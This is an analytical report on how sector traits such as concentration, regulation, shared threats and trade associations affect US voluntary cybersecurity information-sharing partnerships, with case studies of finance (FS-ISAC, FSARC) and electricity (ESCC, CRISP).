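# Sector characteristics that predict the success of voluntary security partnerships

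## What voluntary security partnerships are and how success is judged

A voluntary security partnership is a standing arrangement in which companies and government agencies share threat information or coordinate defence without a legal duty to take part. Governments use these partnerships because private companies own and operate most critical infrastructure, such as banks, power grids, pipelines and water systems. The United States has relied on them since 1998. Their record varies by sector, and finance and electricity are usually cited as successes. The common explanation is that both sectors have a few large firms, existing regulation, common enemies and long-established trade associations. Each of these characteristics is a predictor, meaning that its presence should make a partnership more likely to succeed. Whether the predictors hold depends partly on what counts as success, and meetings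 and members are much easier to count than prevented attacks.

### How a US partnership is built

In 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which required a White House coordinator to encourage companies to create a centre for threat information. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (Sedenberg and Dempsey, 2018) describes how the centre would gather and analyse reports from companies, pass them to the government, and relay private and federal information back to industry. The plan was for one centre to serve the whole private sector, but industries founded their own, and more than 20 existed by the time Sedenberg and Dempsey wrote. Each of these information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) is run by its members and collects, analyses and distributes threat information within one sector.

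A sector works with the government on planning and policy through its sector coordinating council, a self-organised industry body made up of leading operators and trade associations. Its counterpart is a government coordinating council of federal, state and local agencies. The sector risk management agency, the federal agency assigned to work with the sector on its security, chairs the government council. In the energy sector, that agency is the Department of Energy.

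*Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (Brooks, Fixler and Montgomery, 2023) traces the current structure to a 2013 directive by President Barack Obama, which designated 16 critical sectors and gave each a lead agency. Congress later renamed those agencies and wrote their duties into law. Each agency must assess its sector's risks, manage the sector's dealings with government, help the two share information, support the response to incidents and help plan for emergencies. Congress gave the agencies no specific guidance on staffing or funding this work. Only some of them have the power to regulate their sector. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates across all 16 sectors.

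One template thus covers very different industries. Water has tens of thousands of separate systems, while some other sectors have far fewer assets to protect. Energy has separate councils for electricity and for oil and gas.

### The path of one threat report

Suppose security staff at a power company find a hostile program on a server. They send the ISAC an indicator of compromise, a trace such as a file name or network address that other companies can look for on their own machines. The ISAC's analysts compare it with what other members have sent, circulate it, and pass it to the government, which may know more about the attacker. The government sends back a fuller warning, which the ISAC forwards to the other members, and their staff block the address before the attacker reaches them.

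In practice, the company may never share the report. Its lawyers will ask whether the report contains personal data, whether anyone could sue over what it reveals, and whether exchanging it with competitors might breach antitrust law. Companies repeatedly told policymakers that worries about liability discouraged them from sharing.

If the lawyers agree, the first outsiders to read the information are rivals, who learn that an intruder got in and perhaps how. ISACs use contracts to limit what members may pass on, and some exchanges label items with colour codes, known as the traffic light protocol, that set how widely a recipient may share them. Whether security staff know each other personally seems to matter at least as much, and Sedenberg and Dempsey point out that this kind of trust is hard to keep as membership grows.

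Organizations also fear that if they pass the report to the government, an agency with the power to punish them will treat it as an admission of wrongdoing. Sedenberg and Dempsey found that regulatory and police powers sometimes discouraged sharing, but they also quote a practitioner who valued law enforcement because only the police can put attackers in jail. Other interviewees complained that the technical work of connecting to the Department of Homeland Security's automated exchange was an obstacle.

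Reports can also stall between agencies. When a criminal gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, a large US fuel carrier, in May 2021, the company told the FBI. The FBI did not tell CISA for several hours, according to Brooks and colleagues, and neither the FBI nor the company immediately told the two transport agencies responsible for pipelines.

Classification limits what the government can share with companies in return. If government analysts recognise an attacker from secret sources, they can share what they know only with people who have security clearances and approved facilities. One federal programme worked around this by giving classified indicators to a few service providers, including AT&T and Verizon, which could use them to protect many customers. The drawback was that few companies ever saw the information themselves.

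Sedenberg and Dempsey concluded that companies shared relatively little information with the government and that the information they got back was outdated or not useful in practice. They thought the best exchanges with government may be informal ones between people who already know each other. They relied on 16 interviews with practitioners and experts, which can show where reports are held up but can't measure how often this happens.

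### Legal protections for sharing

Congress addressed the lawyers' worries in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (The Act and the agency share the initials CISA, which here mean the agency.) A company that shares threat indicators or defensive measures under the Act gets an exemption from antitrust liability. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists further protections: sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, the shared material is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

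Sedenberg and Dempsey judged that the Act did little for information sharing, because Congress concentrated on liability and neglected trust, reciprocity and the quality of the information. By contrast, the law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), credits the Act's protections with a decade of growth in sharing, but gives no figures. The firm advises companies that benefit from those protections.

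The Act had a ten-year limit and lapsed on 1 October 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. Congress restored it on 12 November, let it lapse again for a few days at the end of January 2026, and then renewed it retroactively until 30 September. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a further stopgap extended it to 11 December 2026, and the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long renewal without an amendment on government pressure over online speech. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that the Senate's leaders were still negotiating on 3 December over a government funding package that might include the defence bill.

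If legal protection matters as much as industry groups maintain, sharing should have dropped when the protection lapsed, but there appear to be only impressions of what happened and no published measurement of sharing before, during and after the gap. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* described the effect on data-sharing as apparently limited. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body for companies that exchange threat intelligence, said a year later that he had not seen "too much change". He added, in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. His members were already committed to sharing, so a fall was least likely among them. The main gap also lasted only six weeks, and companies may have counted on a retroactive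 renewal.

Meetings had a separate legal protection. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public, with notice and records. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was more a legal framework than a committee, exempted the sector councils from those rules. A former CISA official writes in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that this let councils meet privately and at short notice, and choose members for expertise without having to balance public representation. In March 2025 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, ended CIPAC, and the 16 councils lost their legal means of giving the government joint advice.

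The loss of CIPAC went on for more than a year, and there are reports that companies changed their behaviour during that time. The oil and gas sector stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute. Smart Cities Dive reported that industry representatives in several sectors said they had stopped raising some sensitive matters. These accounts come from people who wanted the framework back, and they cover what companies told officials, not whether any attack succeeded as a result. They are still more specific than anything on the 2015 Act's lapse.

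The department announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026, for an initial two years. It adds regional, industry and cross-sector councils to the existing sector ones and keeps the exemption from the public-meeting rules, which CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes from the official notice. Accounts conflict on whether CIPAC's legal protections survive. FDD says they do, but Smart Cities Dive reports that the liability protections do not, and the chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC makes the same complaint. They may mean different protections, since the exemption for meetings has clearly survived. The change in who controls the councils is less disputed. Industry used to choose its own representatives, but CISA must now approve councils, their leaders and their members, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains, so the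 sector councils are less self-organised than they were.

### The four predictors as hypotheses

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a sector's assets or output. The claim is that in a concentrated sector, a large firm bears so much of the sector's losses that defending the whole sector pays for itself, and that a dozen security chiefs, unlike a thousand, can know and trust one another.

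Existing regulation can encourage companies to cooperate voluntarily because the regulator is able to demand more of them. Binding rules, or a credible threat of them, that support a voluntary arrangement in this way are called a regulatory backstop. Regulated firms also already employ people who know how to deal with an agency. However, the fear of admitting problems to a regulator discourages cooperation. If a regulated sector proves secure, it may also be because of the rules rather than the partnership.

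A shared threat is an attacker or method of attack that endangers most firms in a sector in a similar way, so one firm's warning is useful to the others. The system of industry-by-industry ISACs seems to rest on the assumption that threats follow sector lines. The former CISA official writing in CyberScoop disputes this because a flaw in one cloud service or industrial software product can expose hospitals, pipelines and water utilities at the same time. Shared threat is easy to confuse with shared fate, in which one firm's failure damages the others through technical links, lost public trust or new regulation. Shared fate gives a firm a reason to send warnings as well as receive them.

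Mature trade associations supply staff, money, a meeting room and someone with authority to speak for the industry, so a partnership does not have to start from nothing. Brooks and colleagues link the energy sector's good reputation partly to its strong industry-led organisations, but in the same passage they mention ample resources and a capable lead agency, either of which could explain the reputation equally well.

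Finance and electricity are usually said to have all four characteristics, so we cannot tell from their success which ones caused it, or whether any did. CSIS's *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a Washington think tank study based on 38 interviews, finds five elements common to successful partnerships: support from senior leaders, good leadership within the partnership, sound institutional design, real value for participants, and timing. All five describe how people set up and run a partnership, so a fragmented, unregulated industry could in principle have them all.

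### Olson's argument about small groups

The case for concentration goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson considered goods that benefit every member of a group, including those who didn't contribute. Each member is therefore tempted to free ride, benefiting from others' contributions without making any. In a large group everyone may do this, so the good is never provided even though all would be better off with it. In a small group one member's share of the benefit may exceed the whole cost, and that member will provide the good regardless of what the others do.

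An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Let L be the losses that a joint defensive effort would prevent across a sector, s one firm's share of those losses, and c the cost to that firm of contributing. The firm contributes if

s × L > c.

If L = $10 million and c = $1 million, each firm in a sector of 4 equal firms (s = 1/4) gains $2.5 million from its own contribution, so it shares. In a sector of 1,000 equal firms, each gains only $10,000, so it does not share. The sector as a whole would gain a net $9 million in both cases. The break-even share is one tenth, so cooperation fails in sectors of ten or more equal firms.

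Treating firms as equal is a simplification. If one firm bears 30 per cent of the losses and 700 small firms bear 0.1 per cent each, the large firm gains $3 million and pays, while the small firms free-ride. Olson expected this kind of uneven burden. The example suggests that the size of the largest firms matters more than the number of firms.

The other predictors fit into the same inequality. A more widely shared threat raises L. Legal protections lower c, and so does a trade association, by spreading the fixed costs. If c fell to $5,000, even a firm in a sector of a thousand would contribute. A regulatory backstop penalizes firms that stay out. Rivalry raises the cost of sharing. If sharing also handed competitors an advantage worth $2 million, each of the four firms would face a cost of $3 million against a gain of $2.5 million, and none would share. Firms in concentrated industries often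 watch one another closely, so concentration can raise both sides of the inequality.

The model suits paying for a common analyst or monitoring system, from which the payer also benefits, but it fits a single warning poorly. The company that found the intruder already has the information and gains nothing further when others receive it, so it needs another motive to warn them, such as shared fate or the expectation that they will return the favour.

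### Activity measures and security outcomes

An activity measure counts what a partnership does, such as recruiting members, issuing alerts, or holding meetings and exercises. A security outcome is a change in what attackers manage to do, such as fewer intrusions, shorter outages or smaller losses. For example, if a plan for the chemical sector counts the tours offered and attended, both figures could double without any plant becoming harder to attack.

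Low activity is stronger evidence that a partnership is failing than high activity is that it is succeeding, because a partnership can hardly protect anyone if nobody takes part. A better measure is whether companies that received a warning acted on it, and how quickly. An even better one would be how many members were successfully attacked with a given method after its first victim had reported it.

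Such figures are hard to obtain because prevented attacks often leave no trace. A partnership that improves detection will also increase the number of known incidents, which looks like deterioration. Companies that join may already spend more on security than those that don't, so lower losses among members may not be due to membership. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA lost roughly a third of its staff under President Donald Trump. Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from the agency. If sharing has fallen since 2025, researchers would have to separate the effect of the lapsed law from that of the staff losses.

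Wiley Rein credits the 2015 Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign against US telecommunications networks, and says that collaboration between companies and agencies led to the attackers being contained within the country. This is the right kind of claim because it concerns outcomes, but Wiley Rein does not compare them with what would have happened without the Act.

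Most of what researchers know about these partnerships comes from asking participants. The CSIS study, Sedenberg and Dempsey's study, and Sean Atkins and Chappell Lawson's comparison across sectors all rely mostly on such accounts. Participants can reliably report whether they trusted a forum or used its alerts, but they are much less able to judge whether the forum or its alerts made an attack fail.

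## Partnership in the financial sector

Many officials regard finance as a model for other sectors, but much of its reputation comes from people who work in the industry or oversee it. A statement in a U.S. Senate hearing record describes finance as "widely viewed as one of the most advanced sectors" in the priority it gives to cybersecurity. This praises the sector's effort but does not show whether attacks on banks fail more often than attacks on other companies.

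The sector consists of thousands of firms that vary widely in size, including commercial banks, securities brokers and the companies that run payment and trading systems. GAO, Congress's audit office, put their combined assets at about $108 trillion.

### How FS-ISAC grew

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit owned and run by its member companies, was founded in 1999, the year after President Clinton's directive. For years it had little information to pass on. Dark Reading's *How Wall Street Works With The Feds* (2011) reports that members feared for their public image and that submissions arrived about once every six months. Bill Nelson, who became FS-ISAC's chief executive in 2006, described the problem as hard to solve.

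Membership then rose from 68 to 4,200 in about five years. Fortune (2016) reported about 7,000 member organisations, and FS-ISAC's *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency* (2020) reported nearly 7,000 member firms, with users in more than 70 countries, so most of the growth came before 2016. These figures are measures of activity, and one busy member may contribute more than a hundred silent ones.

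In 1999 finance already had very large banks, close supervision and old trade associations, and thieves had an obvious reason to attack all of its firms. The firms still shared almost no information. These characteristics may have helped FS-ISAC grow later, but they were not enough to get it going.

Dark Reading attributes the change partly to familiarity and partly to the option of submitting reports anonymously. Members could also choose which other members saw a report and whether the government could see it. Dan DeWaal, then chief security officer of the Options Clearing Corporation, a clearinghouse for trades, said his company generally let the government see its anonymous reports. Anonymity seems to have made it easier for members to share reports with officials as well as with rivals.

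Attacks became more serious over the same years, so we can't tell how much of the change came from better rules. Jerry Perullo, who chaired FS-ISAC in 2020, gave more weight to the threat. In an essay for FS-ISAC, he argued that it took a danger this large for lawyers and business managers to let longtime competitors talk to one another.

### Rules for sharing among rivals

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* set out how the exchange works now. Every report carries one of four traffic-light markings:

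| Marking | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the recipients the source has specified |
| Amber | Staff of a member firm who need to know, and service providers under a duty of confidentiality |
| Green | All members, peers, and trusted government and infrastructure partners, but not the public |
| White | Anyone |

An unmarked report counts as amber, so it is still handled cautiously if an analyst forgets to mark it. Firms that leave FS-ISAC must still follow the markings on information they received.

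When a bank submits a report to FS-ISAC, software extracts the indicators of compromise and analysts check them against earlier reports. The alert that FS-ISAC then sends does not name the bank unless the bank explicitly agrees. FS-ISAC shares nothing with government partners without the submitter's permission, and even then it withholds the submitter's name. It keeps two liaison staff with CISA and two with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, mainly to bring government reports to members.

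Supervisors may not enter the members' channels, except for authorised agency staff who need the information, for example to protect the agency's own systems. This rule addresses bankers' fear that an examiner will learn what they admit to one another, although a court can still compel disclosure. To comply with antitrust law, members may not discuss prices or business plans, and nobody may use the forum to promote or boycott a security vendor.

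Only regulated financial firms and industry associations can be full members of FS-ISAC. A member's tier determines how many of its staff can use the alert system and whether its fee covers an automated feed of indicators. American banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only critical notices, without joining the platforms. Those that do share no information in return, so FS-ISAC has in effect accepted free riding by the smallest firms.

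Other members get modest rewards for contributing, though no member has to submit anything. A member that wants a seat on the committee that sets the sector's threat level needs a record of sharing. Public news counts as a submission only if the member can tie it to an event at its own firm, which makes it harder to look active by forwarding articles.

### What supervisors contributed

In November 2014 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US financial supervisors, advised institutions of all sizes to join FS-ISAC. The advice followed a cybersecurity assessment of more than 500 institutions which, according to Orrick's *FFIEC Recommends Financial Institutions Join Information Sharing Forum to Mitigate Cyber Risks* (2014), supplemented regular bank examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed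 its bulletin on the subject, *Cybersecurity* (2014), to the banks' chief executives and all its examining staff.

FFIEC's *Cybersecurity Threat and Vulnerability Monitoring and Sharing Statement* (2014) recommends membership, but it says that management "is expected to" stay sufficiently aware of threats. A bank could meet that expectation without joining, for instance by buying a commercial warning service. It might then have to justify the choice to an examiner who had read the recommendation, so joining would be simpler. Lawyers writing on JD Supra told readers that institutions of all sizes "must participate", which overstates the FFIEC's position but suggests how some banks interpreted it.

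According to Perullo, regulators and auditors were citing FS-ISAC as a key control by 2010, four years before the formal advice. This is some evidence that membership counted in a bank's favour, but it does not establish that any examiner marked a bank down for staying out.

FS-ISAC already had 4,200 members by 2011, so the 2014 advice can only have contributed to the later rise towards 7,000. However, regulators had supervised the banks throughout, and the banks may have joined because they expected their examiners to approve.

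Pressure from supervisors probably affects whether banks join FS-ISAC much more than whether they share information. An examiner can easily check whether a bank is a member, but it is harder to check what the bank contributes, because examiners cannot enter the channels and the alerts do not name their sources. A bank could join, read the alerts and satisfy its examiner without ever reporting an attack. Because of this pressure, membership is only partly voluntary, and the number of members is a poor guide to how willing banks are to share.

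Supervisors pushed firms towards a forum that the supervisors themselves could not enter. This suggests that the regulatory backstop helped by keeping up much of the pressure to take part while reducing firms' fear of punishment. Perullo thinks FS-ISAC's independence from government was critical to its success. He is defending an organisation he led, but the rules are consistent with his view.

### The largest banks build a smaller body

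In 2016, eight banks set up the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC): JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BNY Mellon and State Street. All eight could already use FS-ISAC, so they evidently wanted something that a body with 7,000 members did not provide.

According to Fortune, the eight banks believed that hackers were more likely to target them than other members, and they planned to share information faster and more intensively. CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center* reports that the Department of Homeland Security had notified each of the eight earlier that year that a cyber incident there could cause catastrophic regional or national damage. John Carlson, FS-ISAC's chief of staff, called this designation a contributing factor in the center's creation. The banks also wanted deeper analysis of risks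 to the whole financial system and closer work with government agencies, which FS-ISAC listed as the Treasury, Homeland Security and the FBI.

Perullo's essay points to another reason. At small firms, one person often handles threat intelligence, incident response and much else, and people in that position had begun using the intelligence channels for general advice. Large banks have a separate specialist for each job, and these specialists gained least from channels that mixed intelligence with general advice. Groups of large firms had started their own forums, though Perullo complained that these duplicated one another and that firms got in by word of mouth.

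FSARC's work was more like planning than alerting. Its members drew up a confidential register of the processes and technologies whose failure could endanger the financial system, and nearly two dozen scenarios in which an attack on one institution spreads to others. In *Operational Collaboration in Cyber Defense*, a Columbia University teaching case, Steinberg (2021) judges that this work helped with analysis, warning and contingency planning. That judgement is not independent, because Greg Rattray, one of the case's two faculty sponsors, had been an interim co-president of FSARC. The register and scenarios are also outputs of the partnership, and do not show whether a bank would recover faster.

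In 2020 FS-ISAC spun the centre off as the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which included energy companies as well as banks. Its members share systemic importance more than they share an industry. For some purposes, JPMorgan Chase may have more to discuss with a large power company than with a rural credit union.

Finance would count as a fragmented sector by number of firms, but the few banks that bear much of the potential loss joined together and paid for a body of their own. This is consistent with the small-group argument for sectors where losses fall unevenly. The case is not a clean test, because FS-ISAC set up the centre for the eight banks and initially supplied its infrastructure. Carlson said that the centre's products would go to the whole FS-ISAC membership. A small group without the support of a large organisation might have found the task harder.

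*Integration of Effort* (Atkins and Lawson, 2021) concludes from this kind of concentration that the government's current strategy for engaging with industry is flawed, and that the government should integrate its work with that of the relatively few systemically important firms. One obstacle, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The National Security Implications of Cyber Attacks Against the Financial Sector*, is that many of the designated companies are multinational, which makes it difficult for the US government to share sensitive national security information with them.

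### Shared fate through payments

Large banks have a particular reason to care about each other's security, because each relies on payments from the others to make its own. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) estimated how far the damage from one attack would spread.

Economists used 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network for large transfers between banks. The five most active banks send close to half of the money that moves through it, and the top ten send over 60 per cent. For each day of the year, the economists assumed that an attack had left one of the top five able to receive payments but not send them. Other banks, either unaware of the attack or not reacting to it, keep paying that bank as they did on the real day. The attacked bank therefore absorbs money it would normally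 pass on, and the other banks end the day short of funds.

A bank counts as impaired if its reserves at the end of that day fall below a threshold T:

T = m − 2d,

where m is the bank's average end-of-day reserves over the previous 30 days and d is the standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary. Take an invented bank with average reserves of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $1 billion. Its threshold is $8 billion. If it would have ended the day with $10 billion, but $3 billion of that was due from the attacked bank, it ends with $7 billion and counts as impaired. It still has $7 billion, however, so impairment means being unusually short of cash and need not mean failure.

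On average, an attack on one of the top five banks impaired only about 6 per cent of other institutions, but these tended to be very large and together held about 38 per cent of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. Citations of the study that say 38 per cent of "the network" is affected are referring to this share of assets. The journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee's *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), gives 31 per cent, which is still a severe spillover concentrated among big banks.

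The model helps explain why a bank would voluntarily share a warning with a rival. If an attack that stopped JPMorgan Chase from making payments would leave Citigroup short of cash, Citigroup gains by helping JPMorgan Chase block it. The eight founders of FSARC had this reason to warn one another.

The case for warning small banks is weaker. The economists looked for groups of small domestic banks, each with under $10 billion in assets, whose joint failure to pay could impair at least one of the largest institutions. They found such a group on 9 per cent of days, and on 40 per cent of days when they raised the limit to $50 billion. Shared suppliers also link banks. If an attack disabled a service provider with several large and medium-sized clients, an average of 60 per cent of banks by assets would be impaired. A partnership of banks alone may not include such a provider.

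However, shared fate does not give a bank enough reason to protect itself, because the bank does not bear the harm that its weak defences cause to others. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, consider individual institutions unlikely to take this harm into account. In their earlier paper, they suggested that requiring banks to report even minor incidents to regulators, or to share threat assessments and contingency plans with other banks, could make the system more resilient. The model that explains voluntary sharing therefore also supports an argument for making some of it compulsory.

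The damage also depends on when the attack comes and how long it lasts, according to the 2025 article. In late February and early March 2020, as markets reacted to the pandemic, a successful attack on a top-five bank would have had about 50 per cent more impact than during the rest of that year. An outage lasting five days instead of one would have raised the other banks' total shortfall from $160 billion to roughly $1.5 trillion.

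All these figures assume that an attack has succeeded. They don't measure how likely a successful attack is, or whether FS-ISAC makes one less likely. The baseline also leaves out any loans the Federal Reserve could make to banks that ran short of funds.

### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

In 2012 and 2013, American banks suffered a series of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until customers can't reach it. WatersTechnology's *Information Sharing Among CISOs Key to Firms' Protection* mentions news reports that blamed Iran and described the attacks as a response to American and Israeli cyber attacks on its nuclear programme. If the reports are right, the attackers chose the banks because they were American and important, and the threat was clearly shared because almost any large bank could expect to be next.

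The attacks on the banks should be a good test of whether a shared threat leads to useful information sharing. The first victims could have passed on the addresses of the attacking machines, the type of traffic and the filters that worked. If this helped, banks attacked later should have restored service sooner than the first ones did. There seems to be no published comparison of recovery times, and no reliable public measurement of how quickly warnings travelled between banks. Although the attacks are good evidence of a shared threat, they only weakly support the claim that the partnership reduced the damage.

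Shorter outages would not prove that the partnership worked, because banks could also have bought more network capacity or hired specialists to filter the traffic. Banks also had less to hide than they would after a secret intrusion, since customers could see that a website was down. The embarrassment that kept FS-ISAC quiet in its early years was therefore a smaller obstacle to sharing information.

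In late 2009, criminal gangs in Eastern Europe were stealing from companies' bank accounts, and the FBI asked FS-ISAC to help raise awareness. FS-ISAC formed a task force, turned government intelligence into recommendations, and distributed them through the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and community banks. The trade associations were useful because they could reach firms outside FS-ISAC.

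In the autumn of 2010, a computer worm exploited a previously unknown flaw. DeWaal said that members of FS-ISAC's threat committee compared observations over a couple of days and worked out where the worm came from and what it carried, while an antivirus company provided emergency analysis. He said the antivirus companies were learning about the worm at the same time as the members. His account is specific, but he was a participant and did not say how many infections the work prevented.

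The banks' trust in the government had limits, even though they faced a common enemy. Steinberg recounts that in the early 2010s Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, reportedly proposed that companies open their networks to the government so it could screen out harmful software. Financial industry officials were alarmed at what they saw as an unprecedented intrusion.

### Gaps behind the reputation

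In *Cooperation amidst competition*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) assessed how well the financial sector's collaboration with government had actually worked. They used public material and in-depth interviews with people closely involved to trace how and why it developed. They concluded that "considerable gaps remain" and that these gaps expose limits in the policy framework for the sector.

People who helped build a project have reasons to speak well of it, so a critical conclusion based partly on their accounts deserves more weight than their praise would. The study shows that a good reputation is weak evidence of a complete defence, but it does not show that finance does worse than other sectors.

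According to Steinberg's summary, the New York Cyber Task Force, a Columbia University group, found that no existing information-sharing body had developed the operational exchange needed to coordinate a response during a major cyber crisis. Firms may be good at sharing threat indicators but still not know who will do what when a large bank stops making payments.

Rivalry has also limited cooperation. In ISACA's *A Collaborative Approach to Cybersecurity*, a member of the committee that created FS-ISAC describes an attempt to set up a laboratory to test and certify security software for the whole sector. It failed partly because security companies competed with one another and partly because some large financial firms saw security as a competitive advantage. A bank loses little of its lead over rivals by sharing a hostile network address, whereas a common certificate could have given every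 bank the benefit of the best banks' expertise.

FS-ISAC's defenders can reasonably reply to some of this criticism that its purpose was to circulate warnings, and that the government is partly responsible for the failure to plan for national crises. *Testimony of Bill Nelson* (2018) compares FS-ISAC to a neighbourhood watch, which would not be expected to run the emergency services. According to DIGIT, FS-ISAC also argues that small firms around the world benefit when large firms in strictly regulated markets share what they know. Perullo goes further and claims that the firms willing to share were rewarded with the best security records, but he gives no figures, and those firms may have had better security teams to begin with.

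The defenders' most concrete example is Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals controlled remotely. In 2020 Microsoft, several security companies and FS-ISAC identified the addresses of the machines that directed it and, with a US court's authorisation, disabled them. This is closer to a security outcome than issuing alerts is. Steinberg notes, however, that US Cyber Command carried out a separate operation against Trickbot at around the same time, so it is difficult to say how much of the disruption the partnership caused.

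As of January 2025, Eisenbach and colleagues knew of no cyber event with truly systemic consequences for the US financial system. Partnerships may have helped, but banks also spend heavily on their own security and answer to examiners, and a rare disaster can fail to happen for years by luck. Attacks have still harmed individual suppliers, including one in 2023 on ION Markets that left some of its customers unable to book and process derivatives trades.

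The disruptions of 2025 and 2026 should have affected finance less than sectors that rely more on federal help, because FS-ISAC's members fund it and exchange most of their information with each other. However, FS-ISAC's two liaisons still depend on CISA having information to send after its staff cuts. No published figures yet show whether information sharing among banks declined. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan*, which replaces one from 2015, still lists the quick delivery of usable attack indicators as a goal, along with voluntary minimum security practices.

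## Partnership in the electricity sector

Electricity is the other sector that officials usually cite as a success. Banks kept their supervisors out of their information-sharing channels, but electricity companies send reports to an ISAC inside the organisation that writes and enforces their security standards. The sector is therefore useful for studying the benefits and drawbacks of a regulatory backstop.

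### Organised more than concentrated

The three main kinds of American utility are investor-owned companies, public power utilities owned by local governments and other public bodies, and cooperatives owned by their customers. Ballou, Allen and Francis (2016), in *U.S. Energy Sector Cybersecurity*, cite a count of more than 6,400 power plants. A representative of the ISAC told them in 2015 that its members included over 1,900 regulated energy companies and over 4,000 unregulated ones.

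Membership of a mutual-aid scheme gives a rough idea of how unevenly these companies divide the market. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) set up the scheme, whose members help one another restore computer systems after a serious attack. According to the ESCC, the scheme's more than 190 members serve over 85 per cent of US electricity and natural gas customers. Thousands of other companies serve the rest.

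That is lopsided, but less concentrated than Olson's argument requires. If the 190 members were equal in size, each would serve about 0.45 per cent of customers. In the earlier invented example, a firm had to bear a tenth of the $10 million in preventable losses to gain from paying $1 million. A firm bearing 0.45 per cent would save only $45,000. Some utilities are many times larger than this average, but probably none serves a tenth of the country.

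Something other than size must therefore explain much of the cooperation. One candidate is the lack of rivalry. Most utilities that deliver power to homes have a local monopoly, so a utility that warns its neighbour seldom helps a competitor. Another candidate is the utilities' long tradition of helping one another restore power. Neither is among the four usual predictors, but either could matter as much as those do.

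### A council of chief executives

The ESCC is the sector coordinating council for electricity. Its members are chief executives, while most such councils are made up of senior executives below that rank. Brooks and colleagues report that the council, not the Department of Energy, made this choice. They say that having chief executives as members lets the council mobilise resources quickly, carry out decisions and deal with government partners.

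ESCC's *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2013) suggests one reason for the choice, since it defined the council's task as a dialogue between senior industry representatives and administration officials. A cabinet secretary is more likely to take part if the industry representatives can commit their companies. A security manager may need a superior's approval before promising crews or spare equipment during an emergency, while a chief executive can agree immediately.

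ESCC's *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2023) divides 27 seats by type of owner. Counting the co-chairs and the heads of the trade associations, investor-owned companies have 14 seats, public power and cooperatives have five each, Canadian companies have two, and the clean power industry has one. In April 2026, the members ranged from Duke Energy and Southern Company to the municipal utility of Wakefield. The head of each trade association appoints its representatives, and staff from the three largest associations run the secretariat. Without trade associations, thousands of utilities would have no obvious way to choose 27 representatives.

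The charter also allows the council to form a working group only if no more suitable organisation can handle the issue. The issue must meet at least one further test, such as being national in scope or needing the attention of chief executives or senior federal officials. Each group needs defined goals and an end date. These rules keep routine technical work away from people who have little time for it.

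The council can set priorities, start joint projects and agree on a common message in a crisis. When Covid-19 reached the United States, the council assembled more than 300 volunteers, who produced the first of ten versions of an industry guide within days. But the charter gives the council no power over a utility that declines to follow its advice. Participation is voluntary, and no federal agency regulates the council.

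### Monitoring through shared sensors

The partnership's most distinctive project is the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). The Department of Energy developed it with utilities and handed its management to the private sector in 2014. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) now runs it.

A participating utility places sensors on its business network to send data to the program in real time. Analysts supported by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, use software to look for unusual activity. The Department of Energy says they use both unclassified and classified tools and search for patterns across the industry. The program then sends alerts to the sector and, when necessary, briefs individual utilities about what it found on their networks.

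Suppose a server at one utility contacts an unfamiliar internet address. The utility's staff see nothing alarming, but the analysts recognise the address from classified intelligence about a foreign government. They can search the other participants' data for the same address, warn the utilities where it appears, and send an unclassified indicator to everyone else.

This arrangement avoids two of the obstacles described earlier. The government can check a company's data against secret information without first clearing the company's staff to see it. Also, once the company joins, the sensors report automatically, so its lawyers do not have to debate whether to report each suspicious event.

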